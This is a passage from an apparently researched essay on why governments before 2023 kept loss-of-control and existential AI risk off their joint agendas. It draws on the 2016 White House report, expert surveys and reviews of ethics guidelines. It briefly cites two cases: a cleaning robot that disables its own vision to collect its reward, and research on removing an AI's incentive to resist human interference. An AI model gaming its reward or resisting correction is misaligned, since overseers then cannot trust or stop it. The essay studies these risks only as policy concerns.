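Among the proposals relevant to catastrophic risk, the easiest to adopt was probably the one for monitoring AI progress. Kemp and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental panel, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, to measure, track and forecast advances in AI. It would publish a full assessment every three years and could produce faster reports on special issues. The proposal was cheap, had a famous precedent and required no state to stop doing anything. It would also have helped officials prepare for dangerous systems, which is hard to do without knowing how fast AI is improving.

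Governments had already shown interest in such a panel. According to Maas and Villalobos, Canada and France first envisaged what became the Global Partnership on AI along the lines of the climate panel. Maas and Villalobos also cite Roberts's argument that the climate panel followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments, whereas experts still disagreed about many of the risks of AI. It may therefore have been too early for an AI panel, and that is a good reason to expect a weak one, but it doesn't explain why the partnership that governments did create had no group on long-term safety.

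Simon Chesterman came closest to a complete design. He proposed an international agency with a few prohibitions, including one on AI systems that pose "a real risk of being uncontrollable or uncontainable". The agency would write safety standards, help trace those responsible for rogue systems, share information and give early warning of emergencies. A government that signed the prohibition would want to know which systems it covered, but no accepted test existed for deciding whether a future system would be controllable. Diplomats can leave a definition to experts, but the experts didn't have one either. Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, said that nobody knew what to do about the long-term problems.

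### Research on the problem and neglect of the process

Perry and Uuk published their essay on 8 May 2019, two weeks before the OECD adopted its AI principles. They argued that researchers on AI risk had studied which dangers existed and which policies would reduce them, but had paid little attention to how governments make policy. A policy that works in theory may never pass, or may pass in a form that no longer works.

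They illustrated this with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal to build a limited AI that would watch the world and prevent anyone from creating superintelligence. Perry and Uuk asked whether a bill based on this proposal could get through a legislature and the executive with its purpose intact, and whether officials would later use the surveillance for something else. A researcher who asked such questions early might choose a different policy.

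Perry and Uuk also explained why AI risk would be hard to promote even with a good draft. Some policies have organised groups that care about them, but AI risk gave such groups little incentive to form because the problem seemed remote, abstract and uncertain. They contrasted it with noise pollution, which is easy to identify and manage. They suggested that advocates could begin with nearer problems to gain the contacts and credibility to raise existential ones later. They called for a new field of research on these questions, "AI policymaking strategy".

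Their diagnosis fits the proposals fairly well. In Maas and Villalobos's summary, the older designs contain a good deal about what an agency should do but very little about which government would propose it, at which meeting, or what it would offer states that objected. The think-tank brief on AI in the workplace was far less important but much better prepared for a G20 meeting. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, also found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

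This evidence has limits. Perry and Uuk wrote a broad essay to start a discussion, and did not count papers or interview officials. They concentrated on federal republics and said they had not examined how far their argument applied to international governance. Published work may also poorly reflect what officials received. Maas estimated that his review captured at most about 70% of the field's research, partly because much important work was unpublished.

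Not preparing finished proposals may even have been sensible. Allan Dafoe, who led research on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, predicted in a 2020 essay that any blueprint for international control written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". He gave the example of nuclear weapons, which H. G. Wells had imagined in 1913. Wells helped others think about atomic bombs in advance, but the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on technical details, espionage and personalities that nobody could have foreseen. Dafoe wanted researchers to build expertise, credibility and access to powerful people so that they could write a plan when it was needed. He guessed that these accounted for about 80% of the value of AI governance research, and the findings themselves for the rest.

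Dafoe's advice and Kingdon's model lead to different strategies if policy windows are short. An expert who starts drafting after a crisis may finish too late, but a proposal drafted ten years earlier may no longer fit. Asking for a sentence on human control or a panel to track AI progress did not require a detailed plan, however. Both were possible before 2020, and both would still have made sense even if predictions about advanced AI had been quite wrong.

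The events of 2023 also count against the idea that governments had been waiting for a better proposal, because the proposals had changed much less than the audience for them. That spring, after ChatGPT had acted as a focusing event, three of OpenAI's founders called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee superintelligence, and Guterres soon supported the idea, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nindler and Chesterman had already drawn on the same agency. In June a think-tank brief for India's G20 presidency, T20 (2023), called for mitigating "existential AI risks", which was far more direct than the wording of the Saudi brief three years earlier.

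The lack of a ready proposal therefore largely explains why states didn't negotiate a treaty or an inspection agency, since nobody could tell them how to recognise an uncontrollable system or verify that a rival wasn't building one. It does little to explain why they didn't mention the danger in a non-binding text. That would have taken one sentence, and Japan had already drafted a principle of controllability in 2016.

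## The official view that the risk was speculative and distant

A government that considers a danger imaginary or a century away has little reason to mention it in a joint text. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Obama White House released in October 2016, is the clearest official statement of that doubt. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, wrote the report after five public workshops and 161 replies to a request for information, so its officials had heard from both sides.

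### The White House's reasoning

The officials first pointed out how far existing systems were from AGI. AI for single tasks, such as translation or image recognition, had improved remarkably, but decades of attempts to broaden such systems into general ones had made little progress. Researchers also had a record of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The officials wrote that the consensus among private-sector experts was that AGI was at least decades away, and they agreed.

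In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans' broadly applicable intelligence in the next 20 years, or by October 2036.

The officials wrote that if AI systems improved themselves in the way Good had described in 1965, people might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". They added that this scenario had long been a subject of science fiction, and contrasted it with a more positive view that many researchers held.

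Their main argument was that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. They said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and to fund some research on longer-term capabilities. They concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

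If this argument works, a government doesn't have to decide how likely a catastrophe is. An official who expected AGI in 2040 and one who thought it impossible could support the same programme.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quoted a *Wired* interview in which Obama reasoned similarly. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how to keep very capable AI under control.) Obama thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it was three or five decades away, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and figure it out.

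The same priorities appear in the council's pages on diplomacy. The State Department expected the international questions to be privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and long-term employment, and did not list loss of control. Because the G7, the G20 and the OECD worked by consensus, American priorities strongly influenced what they could adopt.

### Which policies suit both cases

Some policies make sense whether or not the fears are justified. The council discussed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so may disable its own vision. This fault is a nuisance in a cleaning robot but could be a disaster in a system that runs a power grid, so research on it is useful in either case. Making AI decisions easier to explain is also useful in either case. In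 *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), Kay Firth-Butterfield, an AI company's ethics officer, said that solving this problem for current systems would make future ones clearer too.

Another example is the council's recommendation that officials track AI milestones at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when one was likely to be reached soon. Officials would learn about an important industry even if AGI was far off, and would have some warning if it was close.

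Other policies make sense mainly if the fears are justified:

- a legal power to stop the development of a system that its developers may be unable to control;
- an international agreement not to build such systems, with inspectors to enforce it;
- a rule that developers must show they can shut down a very capable system before they finish training it;
- a deliberate slowdown until research on control catches up.

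The council recommended none of these. It did recommend steadily increasing public and private spending on AI research, which is good if AI is safe but may be bad if it isn't, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control the results. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Even where both cases call for the same policy, such as funding safety research, a government that took extinction seriously would presumably spend far more on it than one worried about faulty robots.

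The council's best defence is that it was writing about the near to medium term. In 2016 no laboratory was close to AGI, so a power to stop dangerous projects would have had no use, and nobody could have defined its scope. But some policies take a long time to prepare. Even the non-binding principles on autonomous weapons took five years. If a treaty on AGI would take fifteen years, and AGI might arrive in twenty-five, governments would have to start within ten.

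### Objections at the time

Andrew Critch of MIRI had already questioned part of this reasoning in his submission to the White House, which MIRI reproduced. He observed that machine learning researchers often find it quicker to build something and see what happens than to work out the consequences first. He thought this approach was useful for current systems but wrong for superintelligent ones, and he wanted researchers to start developing a theory for reasoning about such systems before anyone ran one. If he was right, solving today's problems would not fully prepare researchers for superintelligence, because they can solve today's problems by trial and error.

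Nick Bostrom's submission listed research that governments could fund immediately. One topic was how to remove an AI system's incentive to resist human interference, so that people could stop even a very capable system in an emergency.

In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) objected that officials had underestimated AI, perhaps to avoid alarming the public. He called for a public right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems, and wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such surveillance is a counterexample to the same-policies claim, since few governments would pay for it to deal with ordinary software faults.

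Some respondents had instead encouraged the White House to be skeptical of the risk. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, urged officials not to use alarming language about a risk that nobody had quantified. The US Chamber of Commerce attributed fears of rogue AI to the mistaken idea that machines can become sentient. The Chamber misunderstood the argument. Stuart Russell's version, like Bostrom's paper-clip example, depends on a machine having a badly chosen goal, and Russell says explicitly that consciousness is not the issue.

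Some in the risk community welcomed the report. MIRI called it "very promising" because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term challenges.

### What AI researchers believed

The White House relied on expert opinion, and its main figure on timing came from a poll by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups, including attendees of two conferences on AGI and the 100 most cited authors in AI, and 170 of 549 people replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2022, and a 50% chance that they would exist by 2040. On average, respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% if such machines were ever built. The average among the most cited authors was 8%.

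The sample was weak. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and were presumably more likely than most to believe in it.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a better survey in May and June 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Their stricter definition required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated most of the questions between June and August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

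| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) |
| Year by which such machines have a 50% chance of existing | 2061 | 2059 |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction: median | 5% | 5% |
| The same: mean | 9% | 14% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 69% |
| Think Russell's problem less valuable to work on now than other AI problems | 63% | 40% |

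The typical researcher in both years thought that AGI was several decades away and would probably turn out well, but gave it a 5% chance of ending extremely badly. In 2022, however, a quarter of respondents put that chance at zero, and almost half put it at 10% or more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a survey from late 2019, found a similar date for AGI, 2060, and a median estimate of 2% for an extremely bad outcome.

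These estimates varied with the wording of the question. In 2016, Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 45 years when they asked about machines outperforming people at every task, and 122 years when they asked about the full automation of every occupation, although the two are logically much the same. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported an aggregate forecast of 29 years from people who had to name a year, and 46 years from people who had to give a probability for a set year. AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and others how likely this was to happen through a failure of human control. The median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second, even though the first outcome includes the second.

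Experts in building AI may not be experts in its dangers either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be the ones who look them up.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was designed to produce more careful estimates. Its organisers brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. The participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations.

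The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants changed their minds.

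The gap doesn't show which group was right. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to predictions about the end of the century. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages.

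The superforecasters still thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, and both groups considered AI a priority for additional resources.

### Whether officials reported only the sceptical half

The White House couldn't have considered surveys that appeared later, but it did have the poll by Müller and Bostrom. Officials cited the poll for its date of 2040 and for the expectation that AI would eventually surpass people. They left out the same respondents' estimate of a roughly one in three chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Officials may have had good reasons to distrust that estimate, but the same reasons would apply to the date.

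Their statements on timing were not quite consistent either. In the main text they wrote that AGI was at least decades away, but in a footnote they gave the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now", and 2030 was only 14 years off. The poll's median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022 and 50% by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 40% by 2036, which is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely", even if the White House's definition of AGI is somewhat more demanding. In another footnote, the officials cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That is as much a reason to doubt a confident forecast that AGI won't arrive within 20 years as it is to doubt early dates for it.

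However, officials fairly represented what prominent people in the field were telling them. At the first workshop, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that there was plenty of time to deal with AGI later, and Conn thought this set the tone for the day. The researchers' association AAAI wrote that most of its field was sceptical about superintelligence, and a rival society's AI group said superintelligence was decades away and might never come. The 2016 survey also supports the officials' view that the problem was not urgent, since most respondents thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable at that time than other work in AI.

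Where advisers trained may have added to officials' scepticism. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in North America expected AI to outperform people at every task in 74 years, while those who took theirs in Asia expected it in 30. A US government that mostly consulted Americans would therefore have heard some of the longest forecasts in the field.

The White House gave a reasonable account of when experts expected AGI and how urgently they wanted action, but a poor account of how dangerous they thought AGI might be. The surveys show that many ordinary AI researchers shared the fears to some degree, but the White House gave the impression that these came from science fiction and a few industry leaders.

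### The 20-year forecast from late 2026

Holdren and Smith's forecast has ten years left to run and could still prove correct, but progress has been faster than most forecasters expected. In 2016, researchers thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a comparable contest for school students, in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that even in 2022, superforecasters gave that result a 2.3% chance of happening so soon, and experts gave it 8.6%.

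One of the White House's own warning signs has also appeared. Researchers had told officials to watch for "transfer learning", in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn Chinese and French, or write poetry in Russian. Language models could do all of this by the early 2020s.

Current forecasts differ widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, and AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an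 intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert.

A larger panel was more cautious still. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert thought this 80% likely to happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. This implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, and a little less by 2036, when the White House's 20 years end. If Patel's estimate is right, the White House was badly wrong to call human-level AI in that period "very unlikely". On the panel's estimate it is still unlikely, but "very unlikely" was too strong.

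The rapid progress since 2016 undermines the claim that AGI was too distant to matter, but it doesn't show that AGI will be catastrophic. The organisers of the 2022 tournament found no relationship between participants' accuracy on questions whose answers were known and their estimates of long-term risk.

### How much doubt explains

Doubt about catastrophic AI risk gave officials a respectable reason to treat it as a low priority, and the State Department's choice of topics suggests that American diplomats did so. Together with the same-policies claim, this doubt also let officials feel that they were already doing what was needed. This probably explains much of the lack of urgency before 2023.

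This view is less convincing as an explanation for complete silence. Officials who doubted the danger could still write about it, as the White House report shows, and Britain's 2021 AI strategy discussed it without predicting when AGI would arrive. The view also makes the change in 2023 hard to explain. The typical researcher's estimates in the summer of 2022 were almost the same as in 2016, but fifteen months later governments were discussing loss of control at a summit. During those months, well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly changed their minds, which may have influenced officials more than any median estimate could.

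Governments also spend time on other disasters they consider unlikely. They have arrangements for asteroids, although the superforecasters thought extinction from AI much more likely than extinction from all natural causes combined. Distant risks can reach the agenda too. States agreed a UN convention on climate change in 1992, when the worst effects were many decades away.

The difference may be that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide and temperature. Officials can defend spending on a rare or distant event if they can see how the risk was estimated. For AI they had only opinions, which shifted by decades when a question was reworded. The view that the risk was speculative was therefore a greater obstacle than the view that it was distant. Better monitoring of AI progress would have helped, and the White House recommended it in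 2016. But when governments founded the Global Partnership on AI four years later, they gave none of its working groups that task.

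## Whether ethics and fairness crowded out catastrophic risk

In 2016 the White House advised that the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the problems already visible. Over the next few years, a large literature on those visible problems developed under the name AI ethics. One explanation for the absence of catastrophic risk from intergovernmental agendas is that people working on AI policy had by 2018 come to see their field as being about bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, which left catastrophic risk out of the discussion.

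Political scientists use the term "issue frame" for a description of a subject that shapes what counts as the problem and who counts as an expert on it. If AI policy is about fairness, then software that wrongly rejects minority loan applicants is a central case, and lawyers and social scientists are the obvious people to consult. Within that frame, a machine that nobody can switch off looks like a different subject.

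Ethics could have displaced catastrophic risk just by using up officials' time. A minister with one afternoon for AI could easily have spent all of it on bias and privacy.

The focus on ethics and fairness could also have influenced whom officials chose as advisers. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) notes that governments and international organisations responded to public fears about AI by appointing committees to draft guidance, including at the OECD, the European Commission, the British House of Lords and the government of Singapore. Specialists in discrimination or data protection would naturally have written about those subjects, and catastrophic risk could then have been left out without anyone opposing its inclusion.

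Some critics argued openly that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, and they may have persuaded officials to leave catastrophic risk off the agenda.

### Why critics called extinction talk a distraction

The critics had a good case. By the late 2010s journalists and researchers had reported wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. These harms had identifiable victims, and governments could often act on them under existing laws. Researchers could also measure bias, as Jack Clark pointed out. Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, by contrast, changed with the wording of the survey question. An official with a limited budget could reasonably prefer to help people known to be suffering.

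The critics also asked who gained from talk of extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this complaint. The journal *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had invested heavily in AI companies and then warned of the technology's dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies could use the subject to look safety-minded while drawing attention away from harm they were causing.

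Someone could accept the typical AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and still think that talking about the risk mostly helps companies avoid rules on the products they already sell.

Swoboda and colleagues examined, step by step, the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, and found it largely unsupported. The argument assumes that such talk has effects such as increasing investment in AI and giving executives more influence, and that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. They also pointed to California, where the governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.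 They added that companies that want to avoid regulation would take a strange risk by telling the public that their products might kill everyone.

They conceded that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Uuk, who also co-wrote the 2019 essay on AI risk and policymaking with Perry, works at the Future of Life Institute. The paper therefore isn't from a neutral party, but anyone can check the Californian record.

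The dates are a bigger problem for the claim that this opposition explains the earlier silence. Most of the critics' well-known statements come from 2023 or later, when catastrophic risk was already getting attention. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess extreme risks, quotes the *Nature* editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors were probably responding to a discussion already under way. Governments also put loss of control on a summit agenda in 2023, even though the critics were at their loudest that year.

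Some critics objected before 2023 that talk of existential risk could distract from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) traces this worry to a 2016 *Nature* article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study published in August 2022, some experts thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. One participant from the arts and humanities said that thought experiments about AGI were vivid and easy to discuss, but that this didn't make AGI the greatest risk.

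So scholars were familiar with the objection well before ChatGPT, but that does not show that it influenced diplomats. It could have mattered most in a small drafting committee, where a few determined members can get a passage removed.

### What the ethics guidelines covered

Reviews of ethics guidelines show more directly what the ethics frame included. Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups, most released after 2016. They sorted the contents into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

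The principle of non-maleficence, or avoiding harm, appeared in 60 of the guidelines, which was most of them, and included safety and security. Harm mainly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury, and less often lost skills or technology advancing faster than regulation. Jobin and colleagues did not list extinction or loss of control among the harms they found.

The review's categories were broad enough to hide a few exceptions. The 84 documents included the Future of Life Institute's AI principles, OpenAI's charter, and a report on malicious uses of AI by the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, OpenAI and others. The risk community was therefore contributing to the same literature as the ethicists. A review that records only whether a document mentions safety can make a charter about AGI look much like a bank's promise to protect customer data.

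This literature also reached diplomats directly. A 2020 report for the committee preparing the Council of Europe's AI treaty extended the review to 116 documents and found growing agreement on the same five principles: transparency, justice, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy (Council of Europe, 2020). Delegates who read it for an overview of global views on AI would have found little reason to raise human extinction.

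Other reviews vary in how they divided the subject. Schiff, Laas and colleagues (2022), in *Global AI Ethics Documents*, summarise a dozen of them:

- Fjeld and colleagues (2020) examined 36 prominent sets of principles and found eight themes, including "safety and security" and "human control of technology".
- Hagendorff (2020) examined 21 documents and named existential threats among the subjects they left out.
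- Zeng and colleagues (2018) searched 27 documents for keywords on ten themes, one of which was AGI and superintelligence, and recommended more attention to it.

The themes found by Fjeld and colleagues sound the most relevant to catastrophe, but a heading about human control may simply mean that a person should review a loan decision. UNESCO's wording on ceding control was similarly about delegation. Zeng and colleagues chose their themes by hand, so AGI's presence on their list doesn't show that it was common in the documents.

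Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) avoided much of this ambiguity by using a finer method in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*. They read 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019, and scored each on 25 topics, giving 0 for an absent topic, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. Two people scored every document separately, then settled their differences in more than 40 hours of meetings.

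The study scored "safety and reliability" separately from "AGI and existential threats", and interest in one did not go with interest in the other. Safety and reliability, which in these documents meant that a product should work properly, was among the five most prominent topics, while AGI and existential threats was among the six least prominent.

Two of their other findings count against the idea that ethics left no room for catastrophic risk. First, the average public-sector document touched on 16.6 of the 25 topics and ran to 39 pages, so officials could have added a paragraph on one more. Second, writers who did discuss AGI and existential threats mostly argued that these concerns should not be a current priority because they were uncertain or unrealistic. This supports the explanation that officials considered the risk speculative.

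The least prominent topics also included misinformation, psychological harm and cultural sensitivity. Misinformation was neglected even though it was a present danger with many vocal critics, so a topic did not have to be futuristic to be left out.

All these reviews are limited as evidence of what states agreed. Only eight of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied came from intergovernmental or supranational organisations. Schiff and colleagues considered only documents available in English, and grouped national governments and international bodies together as the public sector.

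### Economic promotion in American policy documents

Guidelines on AI ethics alone cannot show whether ethics dominated policy, because ethics is their subject. Researchers also have to look at documents that officials wrote for other purposes, as *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) does for the US government.

He started with the documents that the government had listed on its AI website as strategically important, and kept 63 from 2016 to 2020. They included strategies, technical reports, budget papers, requests for information, and the OECD and G20 texts of 2019. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled each relevant paragraph, more than 4,100 in all, using a prepared list of labels that he revised as he went. The labels recorded the problem described, the solution proposed, the events cited and which of three frames the writers used: innovation, ethics or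 geopolitics. He gave each document equal weight when calculating percentages so that a few very long ones would not determine the result.

Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, nearly as many as innovation (59) and more than geopolitics (37). But when Schiff identified the frame that came up most often within each document, it was innovation in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4.

Officials tended to write about ethics in introductions and mission statements, and said less about it in their recommendations. They often valued it as a means to other goals. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". In the G20's text, too, public trust matters because people who don't trust digital technology won't use it.

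Officials most often raised the problem of how to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16% of the problems they mentioned. AGI came up fewer than 63 times in all the documents, less than once per document on average, so Schiff left it out of the detailed analysis.

He also recorded 274 references to focusing events, using the term loosely. About 96% were to events he called traditional: technical advances, victories at games, adoption by industry and government, geopolitical and military developments, and concerns expressed by experts. The rest were to scandals, disasters and protests, which appeared in only ten documents.

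Schiff noted separately that the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present", although the press had covered them widely. The 96% figure doesn't prove this by itself, because expert concerns belonged to the traditional group, so a document that quoted Hawking often would have raised the figure.

These results fit badly with the idea that ethicists had taken over the agenda. If they had, officials would have written at length about wrongful arrests and biased hiring software, but those cases were nearly as hard to find as Hawking's warnings. People worried about present harms and people worried about extinction had both largely failed to get their evidence into American policy. Officials wrote mostly about research funding, access to data, training workers and competition with other countries.

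Governments that promote AI for economic reasons can also accommodate fairness more easily than catastrophic risk. They want their citizens to use AI, and fixing biased products helps because people are more likely to buy products they trust. Fairness therefore got into the documents in a mild form that supported adoption. A warning that the technology might escape control doesn't encourage adoption, and it suggests slowing down. Schiff gives a similar reason why ethics was weak in the recommendations, arguing that officials took up concerns that seemed to have a technical fix, such as privacy, and avoided those that conflicted with their enthusiasm for innovation. He was writing about social reform, but the reasoning applies at least as well to catastrophic risk.

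The study is limited to one country and to the period up to 2020. One person did all the labelling, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, and Schiff did not study congressional hearings, speeches or private meetings. The government chose which documents to list, and may have preferred those that showed its enthusiasm for AI. Counting paragraphs shows what officials emphasised, but not why they left something out.

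Elected politicians seem to have been more interested in ethics than officials were. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined 1,477 messages about AI that members of the US Congress posted on Twitter between 2017 and 2019. The innovation frame appeared in 417 messages, the ethics frame in 413, and competition with other countries in 187. Tweets are not binding, but the near tie between innovation and ethics is a reason not to treat the executive documents as representing all American opinion.

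Public pressure doesn't appear to explain the prominence of ethics either. Schiff compared the politicians' messages with 4.9 million from the public. Politicians' attention tended to follow public discussion of AI in general or its economic side, but not public discussion of ethics.

American priorities also influenced what the G7, the G20 and the OECD could adopt, and their texts similarly emphasize the economy. A focus on economic growth was at least as likely as a focus on ethics to have crowded out discussion of catastrophic risk.

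### Whether attention is zero-sum

The critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms. According to the crowding-out explanation, attention to present harms instead drew attention away from extinction. Both views assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' version in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how large their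 impact would be.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points, though this effect was weaker when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

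The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about one danger don't make people forget the other. They are much weaker evidence about diplomacy before 2023. The article doesn't report whether reading about bias reduces concern about extinction, the effect that the crowding-out explanation depends on. The participants also answered in 2024, when both dangers were familiar.

A survey respondent can rate both ethical harms and catastrophic risk nine out of ten, but diplomats have to divide limited time between them. A ministerial meeting lasts a day or two, and officials have to negotiate each sentence of its declaration beforehand, often in several languages. A chair who adds a session on loss of control has to shorten or drop something else. Ministries also have a limited number of people who understand AI, who can't spend the same hours on two texts. *Anthropomorphism in the age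 of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human qualities in AI, draws the same distinction between individuals and institutions. The experiments are evidence against the idea that concern about one danger distracts individuals from the other, but they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

Swoboda and colleagues defended the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on warming rather than habitat loss or air pollution. This is a fair defence, but it implies that a meeting devoted to one danger will give less time to others. The 2019 meetings on ethics presumably gave less time to catastrophic risk for the same reason.

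Events in 2023 suggest that the time governments could give to AI was not fixed. Catastrophic risk reached the agenda while ethics stayed on it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the Bletchley summit, also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and delegates at Bletchley discussed AI's effects on society. Governments had decided to spend more time on AI altogether, but they did so after ChatGPT's release, so an official in 2019 may still have had to choose between the two subjects.

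Ethics and fairness didn't have to compete with catastrophic risk for attention. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), published two months before ChatGPT, argued that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Officials who accepted this argument could have discussed both subjects under one agenda item.

Crowding out is most plausible where an organisation's mandate determined the subject before drafting began, as at UNESCO, which wanted a text on ethics, and the Council of Europe, which wanted one on human rights. A delegate who wanted to discuss human extinction there would first have had to show that it was within the committee's remit. The delegate could have argued that extinction would end everyone's right to life, but a delegate worried about privacy would not have had to make such a case.

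## How two drafts lost their language on control and long-term risk

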